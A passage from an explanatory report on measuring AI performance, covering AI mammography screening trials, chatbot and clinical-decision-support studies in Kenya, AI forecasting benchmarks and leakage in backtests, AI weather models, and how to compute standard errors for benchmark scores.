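Finding more cancers doesn't always help patients, because some cancers grow so slowly that they would never cause symptoms. Finding one of these, which is called overdiagnosis, leads to treatment the woman didn't need. It also makes a screening method look better. Suppose standard screening of 10,000 women finds 50 cancers and another 18 appear before the next screening, so its sensitivity is 74%. If a new method finds the same 50 cancers plus 14 harmless ones, and the same 18 still appear later, its sensitivity rises to 78% without helping any more women.

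Cancers that appear between screenings, called interval cancers, are harder to dismiss as harmless. A woman usually learns of one because she has symptoms. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* reports that they make up about 30% of cancers in screened women and are aggressive, with a relatively poor prognosis. If better screening reduces their number, it has found some dangerous cancers earlier. The interval cancer rate is still a surrogate for deaths from breast cancer, but a much closer one than the detection rate.

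In the Swedish trial, the AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, a drop of about 0.2 per 1,000 women. AI-supported screening found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000, so there was one fewer interval cancer for every seven extra cancers found. The other six might have been found at the next screening, caused symptoms years later or never caused harm. The *European Cancer Prevention Organization* paper presents the extra detection as a real benefit, because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. That is reasonable evidence, though small invasive cancers can also be overdiagnosed.

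A Norwegian comparison of two versions of one mammography AI shows that the surrogate can improve without any sign of progress on the cancers that radiologists miss. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1% with the older version. For the missed cancers that were diagnosed between screenings (interval cancers), the share was 44.5% with the newer version and 45.0% with the older one.

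### Non-inferiority

The 12% reduction in interval cancers could be due to chance. The ratio of the two groups' rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the true effect could plausibly range from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The trial still met its goal, which was to show non-inferiority.

While an ordinary trial tests whether a new method is better than the old one, a non-inferiority trial checks only that it isn't worse by more than a margin the researchers choose in advance. Here the margin was 20%, so the whole confidence interval had to lie below a ratio of 1.20. Its upper end was 1.18, so the trial narrowly passed, but it would have failed with a margin of 15%.

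This design suits a method with some other advantage. A health service short of radiologists would accept equal results for 44% less reading. Choosing the margin means judging how much harm that saving could justify. An 18% increase would mean about 0.3 more interval cancers per 1,000 women screened, or one more for every 3,200. People would disagree about whether the saving justifies that risk.

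Gommers and colleagues have good evidence that AI-supported reading does not lead to many more interval cancers than reading without AI, and fairly good evidence that it finds a larger share of cancers at screening. The AI group had 75 invasive interval cancers and the other group had 89, which is encouraging, but even with 106,000 women the trial was too small to provide good evidence that AI-supported reading reduces interval cancers.

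### Chatbots and the public

Unlike radiologists who read mammograms with AI, people who ask a chatbot about their symptoms have no training in the task. A randomized study found that they gained nothing from using models that did well on their own. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 people descriptions of medical situations and asked what might be wrong and what to do about it, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Doctors wrote the ten scenarios and set the correct answers. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, any source they liked.

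When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group on either measure.

The models could produce correct answers, but much of that ability was lost in conversations with people, who left out important details and didn't always adopt correct suggestions. A model tested alone gets the whole scenario in a tidy paragraph, which a worried person at home is unlikely to write. Bean and colleagues also tried using a language model to simulate patients, but these conversations didn't predict the problems that real people had.

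The participants were not ill, and someone in real pain might describe it more fully or follow advice more carefully. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. The study also measured answers to written scenarios, so it can't show what happened to anyone's health. But the study is strong evidence against using a model's score on medical questions to predict how well the public will do with the model.

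### Penda Health's first study

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, tested a language model with trained users and real patients. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, used GPT-4o to check the officers' notes during visits. It showed a green light if it detected no problem, yellow for optional advice, and red for a serious concern that the officer had to acknowledge.

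*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers almost 40,000 visits across 15 clinics. Penda randomly gave half of the clinicians in each clinic access to an AI tool. A panel of 108 doctors, 29 of them from Kenya, then graded the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used AI. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (interval 7% to 18%).

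Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only about 39% of patients answered the follow-up call. The published figures imply that the doctors saw a treatment error in more than half of the visits without AI, yet over 95% of the patients who answered felt better. Many of the errors must have had little effect on short-term recovery, either because the illness would have passed anyway or because the harm comes later, as with unnecessary antibiotics.

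The graded notes are an imperfect surrogate because a fuller note can earn a better grade even if the patient gets the same care. AI Consult prompted clinicians to write more, and by the end of the study the typical note was 600 characters long with AI and 490 without. The doctors also agreed with one another only modestly about which visits contained errors. Two language models that graded the same kind of notes estimated a reduction in treatment errors of 19% and 22%, compared with the doctors' 13%. Korom and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have learned to write notes that language models grade highly, because AI Consult is itself a language model that assesses notes. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study, chose the panel and took part in the analysis.

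Patients' reports can also be misleading. Of the patients the doctors judged to have received inappropriate medicine, 7.9% sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate medicine. Some patients probably wanted a prescription and were satisfied once they had one.

Penda ran AI Consult silently for the clinicians without access, so the researchers could see which alerts those clinicians would have received. In one of these visits, the hidden tool raised several red alerts about a young adult with chest pain, who later died. Korom and colleagues judged that the death might have been preventable if the clinician had seen and followed the alerts. Running a model silently protects patients from its mistakes but also withholds its good advice, which is an argument for keeping the silent period short once the model looks sound. An infant also died in the AI group,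 where clinicians had access to the alerts. The tool had recommended oxygen, but nobody knows whether the clinician noticed the recommendation.

### The Kenyan trial of treatment failure

A team that included three of the same researchers then ran another trial in the same network, this time with a patient outcome as the main measure. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included a return visit with unresolved symptoms, a need for emergency care, a missed diagnosis and death. Research assistants telephoned patients on days 3 and 14. Six Kenyan family physicians decided which events counted as treatment failure. Two of them judged each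 event without knowing which group the patient was in.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the researchers estimated that AI reduced the odds of failure by 23%, with an interval from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant, which wouldn't tell most readers that the raw failure rate was slightly higher with AI.

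The raw and adjusted results can point in opposite directions because the two groups' patients came from different mixes of clinics. One clinic, Zimmerman, supplied 23% of the AI group and 9% of the control group. If patients there were more likely to have a treatment failure no matter who saw them, the AI group's raw failure rate would be higher even if the AI had no effect. The adjusted estimate is probably better, but the effect is not well established because its direction depends on the adjustment.

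The surrogate again improved clearly. The family physicians also reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis and for the treatment plan were about 70% higher with AI. But clinicians could copy the tool's suggestions into their notes, so the ratings may partly reflect GPT-4o's writing. More specific measures of care, such as correct use of antibiotics and new diagnoses of high blood pressure, did not clearly improve, although some of these comparisons involved few patients.

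The trial also measured how often clinicians followed the tool's advice. The physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice in 92% to be mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed it fully in only 19.5% of cases and partly in another 57.3%. Clinicians in the earlier study also ignored many alerts in the first month, when the estimated reduction in treatment errors was only 4%. The reduction rose to 13% after Penda made the tool faster, coached clinicians and showed them how they compared with colleagues. The later trial added no incentives to use the tool, so its result estimates the effect of AI Consult in ordinary use. The same model might do more in a clinic that worked harder to get clinicians to follow its advice.

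Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a drop in treatment failure from 2% to 1%. Few tools of any kind would have so large an effect on patients who mostly recover anyway. A 14-day window also misses slower benefits. One clinical officer told NPR that the tool had prompted her to listen to a baby's heart, which led to the diagnosis of a heart defect. Finding the defect early could help the child a great deal without any benefit showing within two weeks.

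Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. Penda's clinics handle about 400,000 visits a year, but the first study collected outcomes for only about 15,000 visits in 11 weeks, because it excluded ineligible visits and patients who did not consent or did not answer the telephone. At that rate, reaching 139,000 would take two years, and GPT-4o was already an old model when the results of the smaller trial appeared.

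## What can be learned when later events settle the answer?

Forecasts are easier to check than most AI output because later events show whether they were accurate. The answer can't have been in a model's training data, and no panel of experts has to agree on it. By mid-2026, the best AI systems forecast about as accurately as top human forecasters in the two main comparisons. Those results are for questions with clear answers that arrive fairly soon.

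### Scoring a probability

A forecast of 70% is neither right nor wrong when the event happens, so researchers score probabilities over many questions. Let p be the stated probability, and let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, define the two usual scores as

Brier score = (p − y)²

logarithmic score = y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p).

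A lower Brier score is better. A forecaster with perfect foresight scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The logarithmic score is 0 at best and negative otherwise, so higher is better.

Both are proper scoring rules, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating its true belief. To prove this for the Brier score, suppose a forecaster believes the probability is q but states p. Its expected score is

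q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

Only (p − q)² depends on the stated probability, and it is smallest when p = q.

The table scores three forecasts, using natural logarithms.

| Stated probability | Did it happen? | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Yes | 0.01 | −0.105 |
| 60% | No | 0.36 | −0.916 |
| 20% | No | 0.04 | −0.223 |
| Average | | 0.137 | −0.415 |

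A bolder forecaster might have said 100%, 100% and 0%. Both forecasters were on the right side of 50% for two of the three questions, so their accuracy is the same. But the bolder forecaster's Brier score is 0.333, worse than answering 50% every time, and their logarithmic score is infinitely bad because they gave zero probability to an outcome that happened. Accuracy is not a strictly proper score, since it counts 51% and 99% as the same answer.

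### Calibration and sharpness

A forecaster that always predicts the base rate (the overall frequency of such events) can be perfectly calibrated but useless. Useful forecasts also need sharpness, which is how far the probabilities move away from the base rate towards 0 or 100%.

A better-calibrated forecaster can be less useful. Paleka and colleagues illustrate this with a conclave of 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. One forecaster gives each cardinal a 1% chance and is perfectly calibrated, because one in 100 of those forecasts comes true. Another gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to everyone else. Its calibration is worse, because 20% of its 10% forecasts come true, but its forecasts are much more useful.

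The Brier score accounts for both properties. If researchers group the forecasts by stated probability, the average score is

calibration error − separation + b(1 − b),

where b is the base rate and separation measures how much the groups' actual frequencies differ from it. The first forecaster has no calibration error and no separation, so it scores 0.0099. The second has a calibration error of 0.0005 and a separation of 0.0019, so it scores about 0.0085, which is better. Sharp forecasts improve the score only if the events given higher probabilities do happen more often.

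### ForecastBench

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a benchmark made up only of questions about events that have not yet happened. Every two weeks, it releases a new set containing two kinds of questions. Software uses public records to generate "dataset questions", such as whether there will be more protests in Niger next month. These require forecasts over periods from seven days to ten years. "Market questions" come from sites where people already bet on or forecast events.

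The human comparison comes from July 2024, when superforecasters (people with consistently strong records in forecasting tournaments) answered 200 questions and clearly beat every model. Newer models have answered different questions, so the benchmark adjusts each score for difficulty. On market questions, it subtracts the market price's Brier score from the forecaster's. On the 57 market questions from 2024 that had been settled by August 2026, the superforecasters' Brier score was 0.083 and the market's was 0.100, so the superforecasters' adjusted score is −0.017.

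In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger's *How well can large language models predict the future?* gave GPT-4.5 a score of 0.101 and superforecasters 0.081, where lower is better. It projected that models would catch up in November 2026, with an interval from December 2025 to January 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that by July 2026, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The p-value for Cassi's system was 0.41, so a gap of that size could easily arise by chance between equally good forecasters. Cassi also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no AI system had done before.

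Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts are two years old and came from people working largely alone, without the discussion and updating superforecasters normally rely on. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in the answer, but the objection is sound. The institute itself warns that its extrapolation from 2024 becomes less reliable over time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

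The leaderboard scores models on a Brier Index, where, according to Epoch AI, 100 is perfect and 50 is an uninformed guess. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6 in four months, although their forecasts had not changed. It fell because the index depends on the difficulty of the whole pool of questions, which had become harder. A model's score from April therefore can't be compared with another model's score from August.

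### Professionals against bots on Metaculus

The forecasting site Metaculus avoids the problem of an old baseline by having people and AI systems answer the same questions in the same season. On yes-or-no questions, it compares the median forecast of ten professionals with the median forecast of ten leading bots. The bots can't see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus picks the ten bots by their results on other questions, so a bot can't be selected because of lucky guesses on the shared ones.

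The comparison uses a logarithmic score. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is 100 × ln(*b*/*p*), where *b* and *p* are the probabilities that the bots and the professionals gave to what happened. A score of −20 means that the professionals typically gave the right answer a probability about 1.22 times as high as the bots did.

| Season | Bots' average score against professionals |
|---|---|
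| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 (May–August) | −0.26 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a p-value of 0.935 for the summer gap, which makes it a statistical tie. The teams may still differ in skill, because the p-value implies a standard error of about 3 points, and a true lead of 6 points for either side would fit the data. A lead of 20 points, like the one a year earlier, would not fit.

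Individual professionals still did better than individual bots. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring. Adding more bots to the team didn't help. A team of all 274 scored −12.1, probably because the weaker bots pulled the median away from the better forecasts.

AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* that AI systems also took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup that ended in September 2026, an open contest that no AI had won before. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported that a bot was already first on 20 August, when AI systems held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with a company that makes forecasting bots.

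First place in a single contest is weak evidence of being the best forecaster. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) cites a calculation in which a perfect forecaster competes against a clearly noisier one over 50 questions, and the noisier one wins 24% of the time. With hundreds of entrants, luck matters more. The two top places add some support to the team comparison, which is the better evidence.

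### Leaked answers in backtests

Because waiting for events takes months, many researchers use backtests, in which a model forecasts past events as if they had not happened yet. Backtests give quick results, but the answers can leak to the model in several ways.

The choice of questions can give away the answer. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a 2021 question, "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100 years old?" She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a model that knows it is being tested in 2025 on settled questions can deduce that the answer is no. At least 3.8% of the questions in one well-known dataset, and at least 10% in another, had this kind of flaw. Search tools can also leak answers, because web pages can be updated while keeping their original dates, and today's search engines rank old pages by what later became important. A search for "Wuhan" restricted to dates before December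 2018 prominently returned pages about the city's virology institute.

A model may also have memorised the event in training. Telling it to ignore later events doesn't work, according to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), because models can't reliably identify when they learned something. The standard check is to compare a model's scores on events before and after its training cutoff, the date when its training data end. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, ran a similar check on five leading models using only events after their cutoffs, which the models could not have memorised. Four of the five did better on the earlier questions, so they still appeared to have memorised answers. Models legitimately forecast the weeks after their cutoff better than the following year, because they have more information about the world shortly before the cutoff.

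Zhang and Stadie prove that no amount of backtest data can separate this effect from leakage without outside information. Even a slight leak can matter. Suppose a model without leakage would have given a 40% chance to an event that happened, for a Brier score of 0.36. If a vague memory moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, the score drops to 0.09, which is 75% of the improvement that knowing the answer would give. In general, moving a forecast a fraction w of the way to the truth gives w(2 − w) of the full improvement.

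They offer two ways to measure the leak. The first is to look for a sudden jump in error at the training cutoff, which suggests memorisation because legitimate knowledge should fade gradually as questions move past that date. The second is to compare the tested model with one whose training ended before all the events. If the comparison model's performance changes over time as the tested model's would without leakage, any extra change in the tested model is leakage. The researchers found no significant leakage at the cutoffs they tested in five leading models that the ordinary check would have flagged, though they could have missed small leaks.

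### Copying the market

A model can't have memorised the answers to live questions, but it can still copy other people's forecasts. ForecastBench includes a recent market price in the prompt for many of its market questions. GPT-4.5's answers correlated at 0.994 with those prices, and for 26 of 122 questions it submitted the exact price. Bastani and colleagues conclude that its high rank on these questions is weak evidence of its own ability.

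Dominus measured how much the price helps. ForecastBench's own test models typically scored 51.5 on the Brier Index without the price, almost the same as an uninformed guess, and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored about 70.9, so the models made the forecast they were given slightly worse.

Of 527 entries with enough settled questions, 442 did significantly worse than the market price on the day forecasts were due. That price was ten days newer than the one in the prompt, so it was hard to beat for anyone who didn't look up the current price. No entry did demonstrably better than the market after a correction for running 527 tests. But tested on their own, Cassi's system and the 2024 superforecasters each beat the market by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.004 and 0.017). Dominus treats these two separately, which is reasonable because other people had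 singled them out before the analysis.

A model that copies market prices may be of little use even to a company that only wants accurate probabilities, because the company could read those prices for free and many of its own questions will have no market. Paleka and colleagues recommend showing every forecaster the market price and measuring how much each one improves on it.

### Questions with one cause

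Many questions can depend on the same event. The accuracy of forecasts made in September 2024 about US student loans, tariffs and climate rules for 2025 depended partly on who won the presidential election. A forecaster who guessed the winner correctly would have looked skilled on all of them.

*What a Shorter Contest Really Costs* (2026), a study of esports, gives a formula for how much information related results contain. If every pair among N results has a correlation of ρ, they are worth

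N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent results. With a correlation of just 0.05, 100 questions are worth about 17 independent ones, and 1,000 are worth fewer than 20. Real sets of questions are less extreme, because a question about Tesla's deliveries has little to do with one about an election in Chile. Evaluators can allow for such links with clustered standard errors, which treat related questions as a group. Questions that ask about the same quantity after 7, 30 and 90 days need this treatment too.

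Gambling can also win a forecasting contest when many questions depend on the same event. Suppose 20 questions all depend on an election that is a coin toss, and lower scores are better. An honest forecaster answers 50% each time and scores 0.25. A gambler who picks a winner and answers 0% or 100% scores either 0 or 1. The gambler's expected score is 0.5, twice as bad, but the gambler still finishes first half the time. A proper scoring rule rewards honesty on average, but it doesn't make honesty the best way to win a contest. When many systems compete, the one at the top may be a lucky gambler. Testing the leaders again in a period with different major events would expose most lucky gamblers.

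### Slow answers and the choice of questions

A ten-year forecast made in 2026 will get its final score in 2036, when nobody will be using the model. ForecastBench provisionally scores forecasts on unsettled market questions against the latest crowd forecast. This gives an earlier result but penalises a model that is right when the crowd is wrong. The benchmark also waits 50 days before adding a new model to its main leaderboard, because early scores are unreliable. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* points out that the settled questions are mostly about the near future and rich in data, which gives computers an advantage. The harder long-range questions have not yet been settled.

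The choice of questions can also determine which forecaster looks better. About half of ForecastBench's original question bank came from a single database of armed conflict and protests, although the benchmark samples equally from each source to limit the effect. Prediction markets attract questions about sport, cryptocurrency and US politics. About half of the market questions that Dominus studied had prices within 5 percentage points of 0 or 100%, so there was little left to predict on those questions.

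Skill at forecasting rare events also has little effect on an average Brier score. Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 questions with even odds and 50 about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the other questions scores about 0.125. A forecaster who knows only the 5% chance for the rare events, but improves the Brier score on the even-odds questions from 0.25 to 0.15, scores about 0.10 overall. An insurer would probably prefer the first forecaster, even though the second would rank higher on the benchmark.

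### Weather forecasts

Weather services have far more data for checking forecasts. They predict the same quantities every day at thousands of places and compare the forecasts with observations within days. One storm still affects many stations at once, but a year contains many separate weather patterns.

Modern services use ensembles, which are sets of forecasts that together show the range of likely weather. Forecasters score them with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). For every possible threshold, such as "at most 20°C", the share of the ensemble below it is a probability forecast with its own Brier score. The CRPS adds up these Brier scores across all thresholds. For M forecasts x₁ to x_M and an observed value y, it equals

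(1/M) Σ|xᵢ − y| − (1/(2M²)) ΣΣ|xᵢ − xⱼ|.

The first term is the average error, and the second is a credit for spread, which is subtracted. A lower score is better. Suppose three forecasts are 18°C, 20°C and 22°C, and the temperature turns out to be 21°C. The average error is 1.67 and the credit for spread is 0.89, so the CRPS is 0.78°C. Three identical forecasts of 20°C would score 1. But if the temperature had been exactly 20°C, the identical forecasts would have scored 0 and the spread-out ones 0.44. An ensemble scores best in the long run when its spread matches the real uncertainty.

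The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running an AI model, AIFS, alongside its physics-based model in February 2025, and added an ensemble version that July. AIFS learns from decades of past weather instead of solving the equations of the atmosphere. The centre reported that the AI ensemble beat the physics-based one on many measures, by up to 20%, though the typical gain is smaller. AIFS still relies on the physics-based system for the estimate of current weather that its forecasts start from.

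AI models have a weaker record on extremes. *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2025) compared the centre's physics-based model with several AI models, including GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, on record heat, cold and wind. The physics-based model was more accurate, and the AI models tended to underestimate how far the weather would exceed the old records. These AI models produce single forecasts, so the result is only indirect evidence about the AIFS ensemble. But the AIFS grid is too coarse to capture the strongest winds near the centre of a tropical cyclone. Its points are about 30 km apart, compared with 9 km for the physics-based model. A service could reasonably use AIFS for next week's temperatures and the physics-based model for a cyclone's peak winds.

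A model that predicted a record every day would look excellent if it were tested only on days when records fell. A fair test of extremes also has to count false alarms, which forecasters can do by scoring every day with a version of the CRPS that gives more weight to extreme values.

### Tasks without a clear answer

Some evidence suggests that forecasting skill extends to less clearly defined judgments. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) reports a tournament in which models and people ranked business ventures before anyone knew how they would do, a task closer to a business decision than predicting next month's protests in Niger. Gemini 2.5 Pro's ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with the results, while the rankings of three investors with MBAs ranged from 0.04 to 0.45. The paper's threshold for statistical significance, a correlation of 0.31, implies only about 30 ventures, and three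 investors are too few to represent the profession.

A model could predict ordinary events very well and still misjudge the effect of an action, because predicting what will happen doesn't require knowing what causes it. A company that asks a model whether to launch a product in February or June would need a randomized trial to check the advice, such as launching in February in randomly chosen cities and in June in the rest.

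Forecasting tests also give the model a question and precise rules for settling it, whereas someone asking for advice often doesn't know which question matters. A company can turn parts of a strategy memo into forecasts, such as "our main competitor will cut its prices by March", and score them as the dates pass. This would reveal whether a model is overconfident about competitors, but the strategy could still be bad even if every forecast in the memo came true.

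## How is the uncertainty of a benchmark score calculated?

The basic method is to divide the variance of the question scores by the number of questions and take the square root, which gives the standard error. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, set out the version that many evaluators now follow, with changes for related questions and for comparisons between models. With fewer than a few hundred questions, the basic interval is often too narrow, and other methods work better.

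### The standard error of one score

Miller treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger population of possible questions. The aim is to estimate a model's accuracy across that population, which NIST calls generalized accuracy. Benchmark designers don't actually draw questions at random, so the estimate applies best to other questions the same designers might have written.

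Suppose a model answers 140 of 200 questions correctly. Each question scores 1 or 0, and the average score p is 0.7. The variance is the average squared distance from that average. Since 70% of the scores are 0.3 above it and 30% are 0.7 below it, the variance is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, which equals p(1 − p). If the n questions are independent, the variance of the total score is n times as large. Dividing the total by n to get an average divides the variance by n², which leaves

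SE = √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.21/200) = 0.032, or 3.2 percentage points.

The interval relies on the central limit theorem, which implies that the average of many independent scores approximately follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. About 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre, so the interval here runs from 63.6% to 76.4%.

If questions can earn partial credit, p(1 − p) overstates the variance. The evaluator should calculate the variance from the scores, as Σ(sᵢ − s̄)²/(n − 1), where sᵢ is the score on question i and s̄ is the average. Miller points out that Meta's report on its Llama 3 models used the formula for right-or-wrong scores on partial-credit scores too, which made some of its intervals too wide.

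### Questions in groups

Like forecasts that depend on the same election, questions about the same passage of text are not independent, because a model that misunderstands the passage may get all of them wrong. Miller's formula for the clustered standard error is

SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄).

The sum covers every pair of different questions i and j about the same passage, counted in both orders. If the model tends to get such questions right or wrong together, most of the products are positive and the standard error grows.

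With m questions in every group and a correlation of ρ between questions in the same group, the formula multiplies the variance by about 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Suppose the 200 questions cover 40 passages, with five questions on each and a correlation of 0.3. The variance is then 2.2 times as large, the standard error rises from 3.2 to 4.8 points, and the interval widens to 60.6% to 79.4%. The 200 questions provide about as much information as 91 independent ones. The narrower interval, which ignores the passages, would contain the true accuracy only about 81% of the time.

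The effect of clustering varies a lot between real benchmarks. Miller calculated standard errors with and without clustering for Anthropic models on three of them. The clustered standard error was 3.05 times as large as the unclustered one on DROP, a reading test, and 1.88 times as large on MGSM, which translates the same maths problems into many languages. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 1.10 times as large. A ratio of 3.05 means that a DROP score is about as precise as a score from a ninth as many independent questions.

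### Two models on the same questions

Suppose a second model answers 148 of the 200 questions correctly, or 74%. Treating the questions as independent again, for simplicity, gives a standard error of 3.1 points. If the models had answered different questions, the variances would add, and the standard error of the difference would be √(3.2² + 3.1²), or 4.5 points, which is larger than the 4-point lead.

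Because the models answered the same questions, the evaluator can compare them question by question. Suppose they disagree on 20 questions, with the second model right on 14 and the first on 6. The differences are then +1 on 14 questions, −1 on 6 and 0 on the other 180. Their average is 0.04 and their variance is 20/200 − 0.04², or 0.098, so

SE(paired) = √(0.098/200) = 0.022, or 2.2 percentage points.

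The interval for the second model's lead is −0.3 to 8.3 points. It just includes zero, so the result suggests that the second model is better but doesn't meet the usual standard for statistical significance.

Pairing halved the standard error, a reduction that would otherwise have required about four times as many questions. It works because some questions are easy for both models and others are hard for both, and subtracting one model's score from the other's on each question cancels out this shared difficulty. The gain depends on the correlation between the models' scores, which is 0.76 here. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between frontier models on popular benchmarks. With a correlation of 0.5, the paired standard error in this example would be 3.2 points.

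That equals the standard error of the first model's own score. Wang (2025) examined more than 100,000 pairs of models in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* and found that this holds approximately on many benchmarks. The rule is useful to a buyer who has only the two models' percentage scores and can't check which questions each model got right.

*Spark-LLM-Eval* (Mitra, 2026) recommends McNemar's test for right-or-wrong scores. The test uses only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. If the models were equally good, each of these 20 questions would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 14 to 6 would occur about 12% of the time. So this test also doesn't establish that either model is better.

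Comparing more models also increases the chance of mistaking luck for a real difference. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models answering the same 400 questions. In 19% of the simulations, at least one of the six pairs showed a "significant" difference. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons, and it reduced that figure to 4%. Among six real models tested on 1,497 questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, 5 of the 15 pairs differed significantly before the correction and 3 after it.

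### Several answers to each question

A language model may answer the same question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. The variance of its scores therefore has two parts. One comes from differences in difficulty between questions, and the other from chance in the answers. If the model answers each question K times and the evaluator averages the results, only the second part shrinks:

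SE = √((V(questions) + V(answers)/K)/n).

In the 200-question example, suppose that 0.09 of the 0.21 variance comes from the questions and 0.12 from the answers. With one answer per question the standard error is 3.2 points, and with four it is 2.4. Even with unlimited answers it would be 2.1, and only more questions would reduce it further.

An evaluator who collects five answers to each of the 200 questions might mistakenly treat them as 1,000 independent results and report a standard error of 1.4 points, although no number of answers could bring it below 2.1. The evaluator should instead average the answers to each question and calculate the standard error from those 200 averages. It is also a mistake to run the whole benchmark five times and report only how much the five totals vary, because this measures chance in the answers but not in the choice of questions. Wang notes that this variation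 is enough if people care only about those exact questions, as with a driving test whose questions are public.

Repeated answers help most in paired comparisons. Pairing removes much of the variation caused by question difficulty, so most of the remaining variation often comes from chance in the answers. HumanEval, a coding benchmark, has 164 questions. Wang calculates that two models scoring near 50% on it would have to differ by 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant in an unpaired comparison, or by 8 points in a paired one. Pairing and averaging many answers to each question lowers the required difference to between 2 and 4 points.

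For a multiple-choice test that a model answers without reasoning first, the evaluator can often avoid sampling by using the probability the model gives to the correct option as its score. Miller advises against reducing noise by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. Lowering it can also change the score, so the evaluator would be measuring a different system from the one people use. In one of his examples, a model's average accuracy on true-or-false questions rises from 67% to 75% when the temperature drops to zero.

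### How many questions are enough?

Power is the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size if the difference is real. Evaluators usually aim for 80%. For a paired comparison at the usual 5% threshold, the number of questions needed is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V/δ²,

where V is the variance of the difference on a single question and δ is the true difference between the models. The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power.

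In the example V is 0.098, so detecting a true difference of 4 points takes about 480 questions. With only 200, an evaluator would have a 44% chance of detecting it and could reliably detect only differences of 6 points or more. Since δ is squared, detecting a difference of 2 points takes four times as many questions as one of 4 points. It's best to do this calculation before running the benchmark, using V from earlier models.

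Miller calculates that detecting a difference of 3 points between two models whose scores have a correlation of 0.5 takes 969 questions, and he suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000. But the calculation mistakenly uses a V of 1/9. His assumptions give 1/12 + 1/12 − 2 × 1/24, which is 1/12, so the answer should be about 727. Many of the benchmarks that people now care about have far fewer questions than that, so his broader point still holds.

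Collecting more answers per question can partly make up for having few questions. In another of Miller's examples, with 198 questions and the same error corrected, collecting ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest reliably detectable difference from about 13 points to about 7.

### Where the simple interval fails

In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue against using the central limit theorem (CLT) for small benchmarks. They accept that it works with thousands of questions, but difficult or specialised tests often have far fewer. The maths competition AIME has 15 questions, and MLE-bench, a test of machine learning engineering, has 75 tasks.

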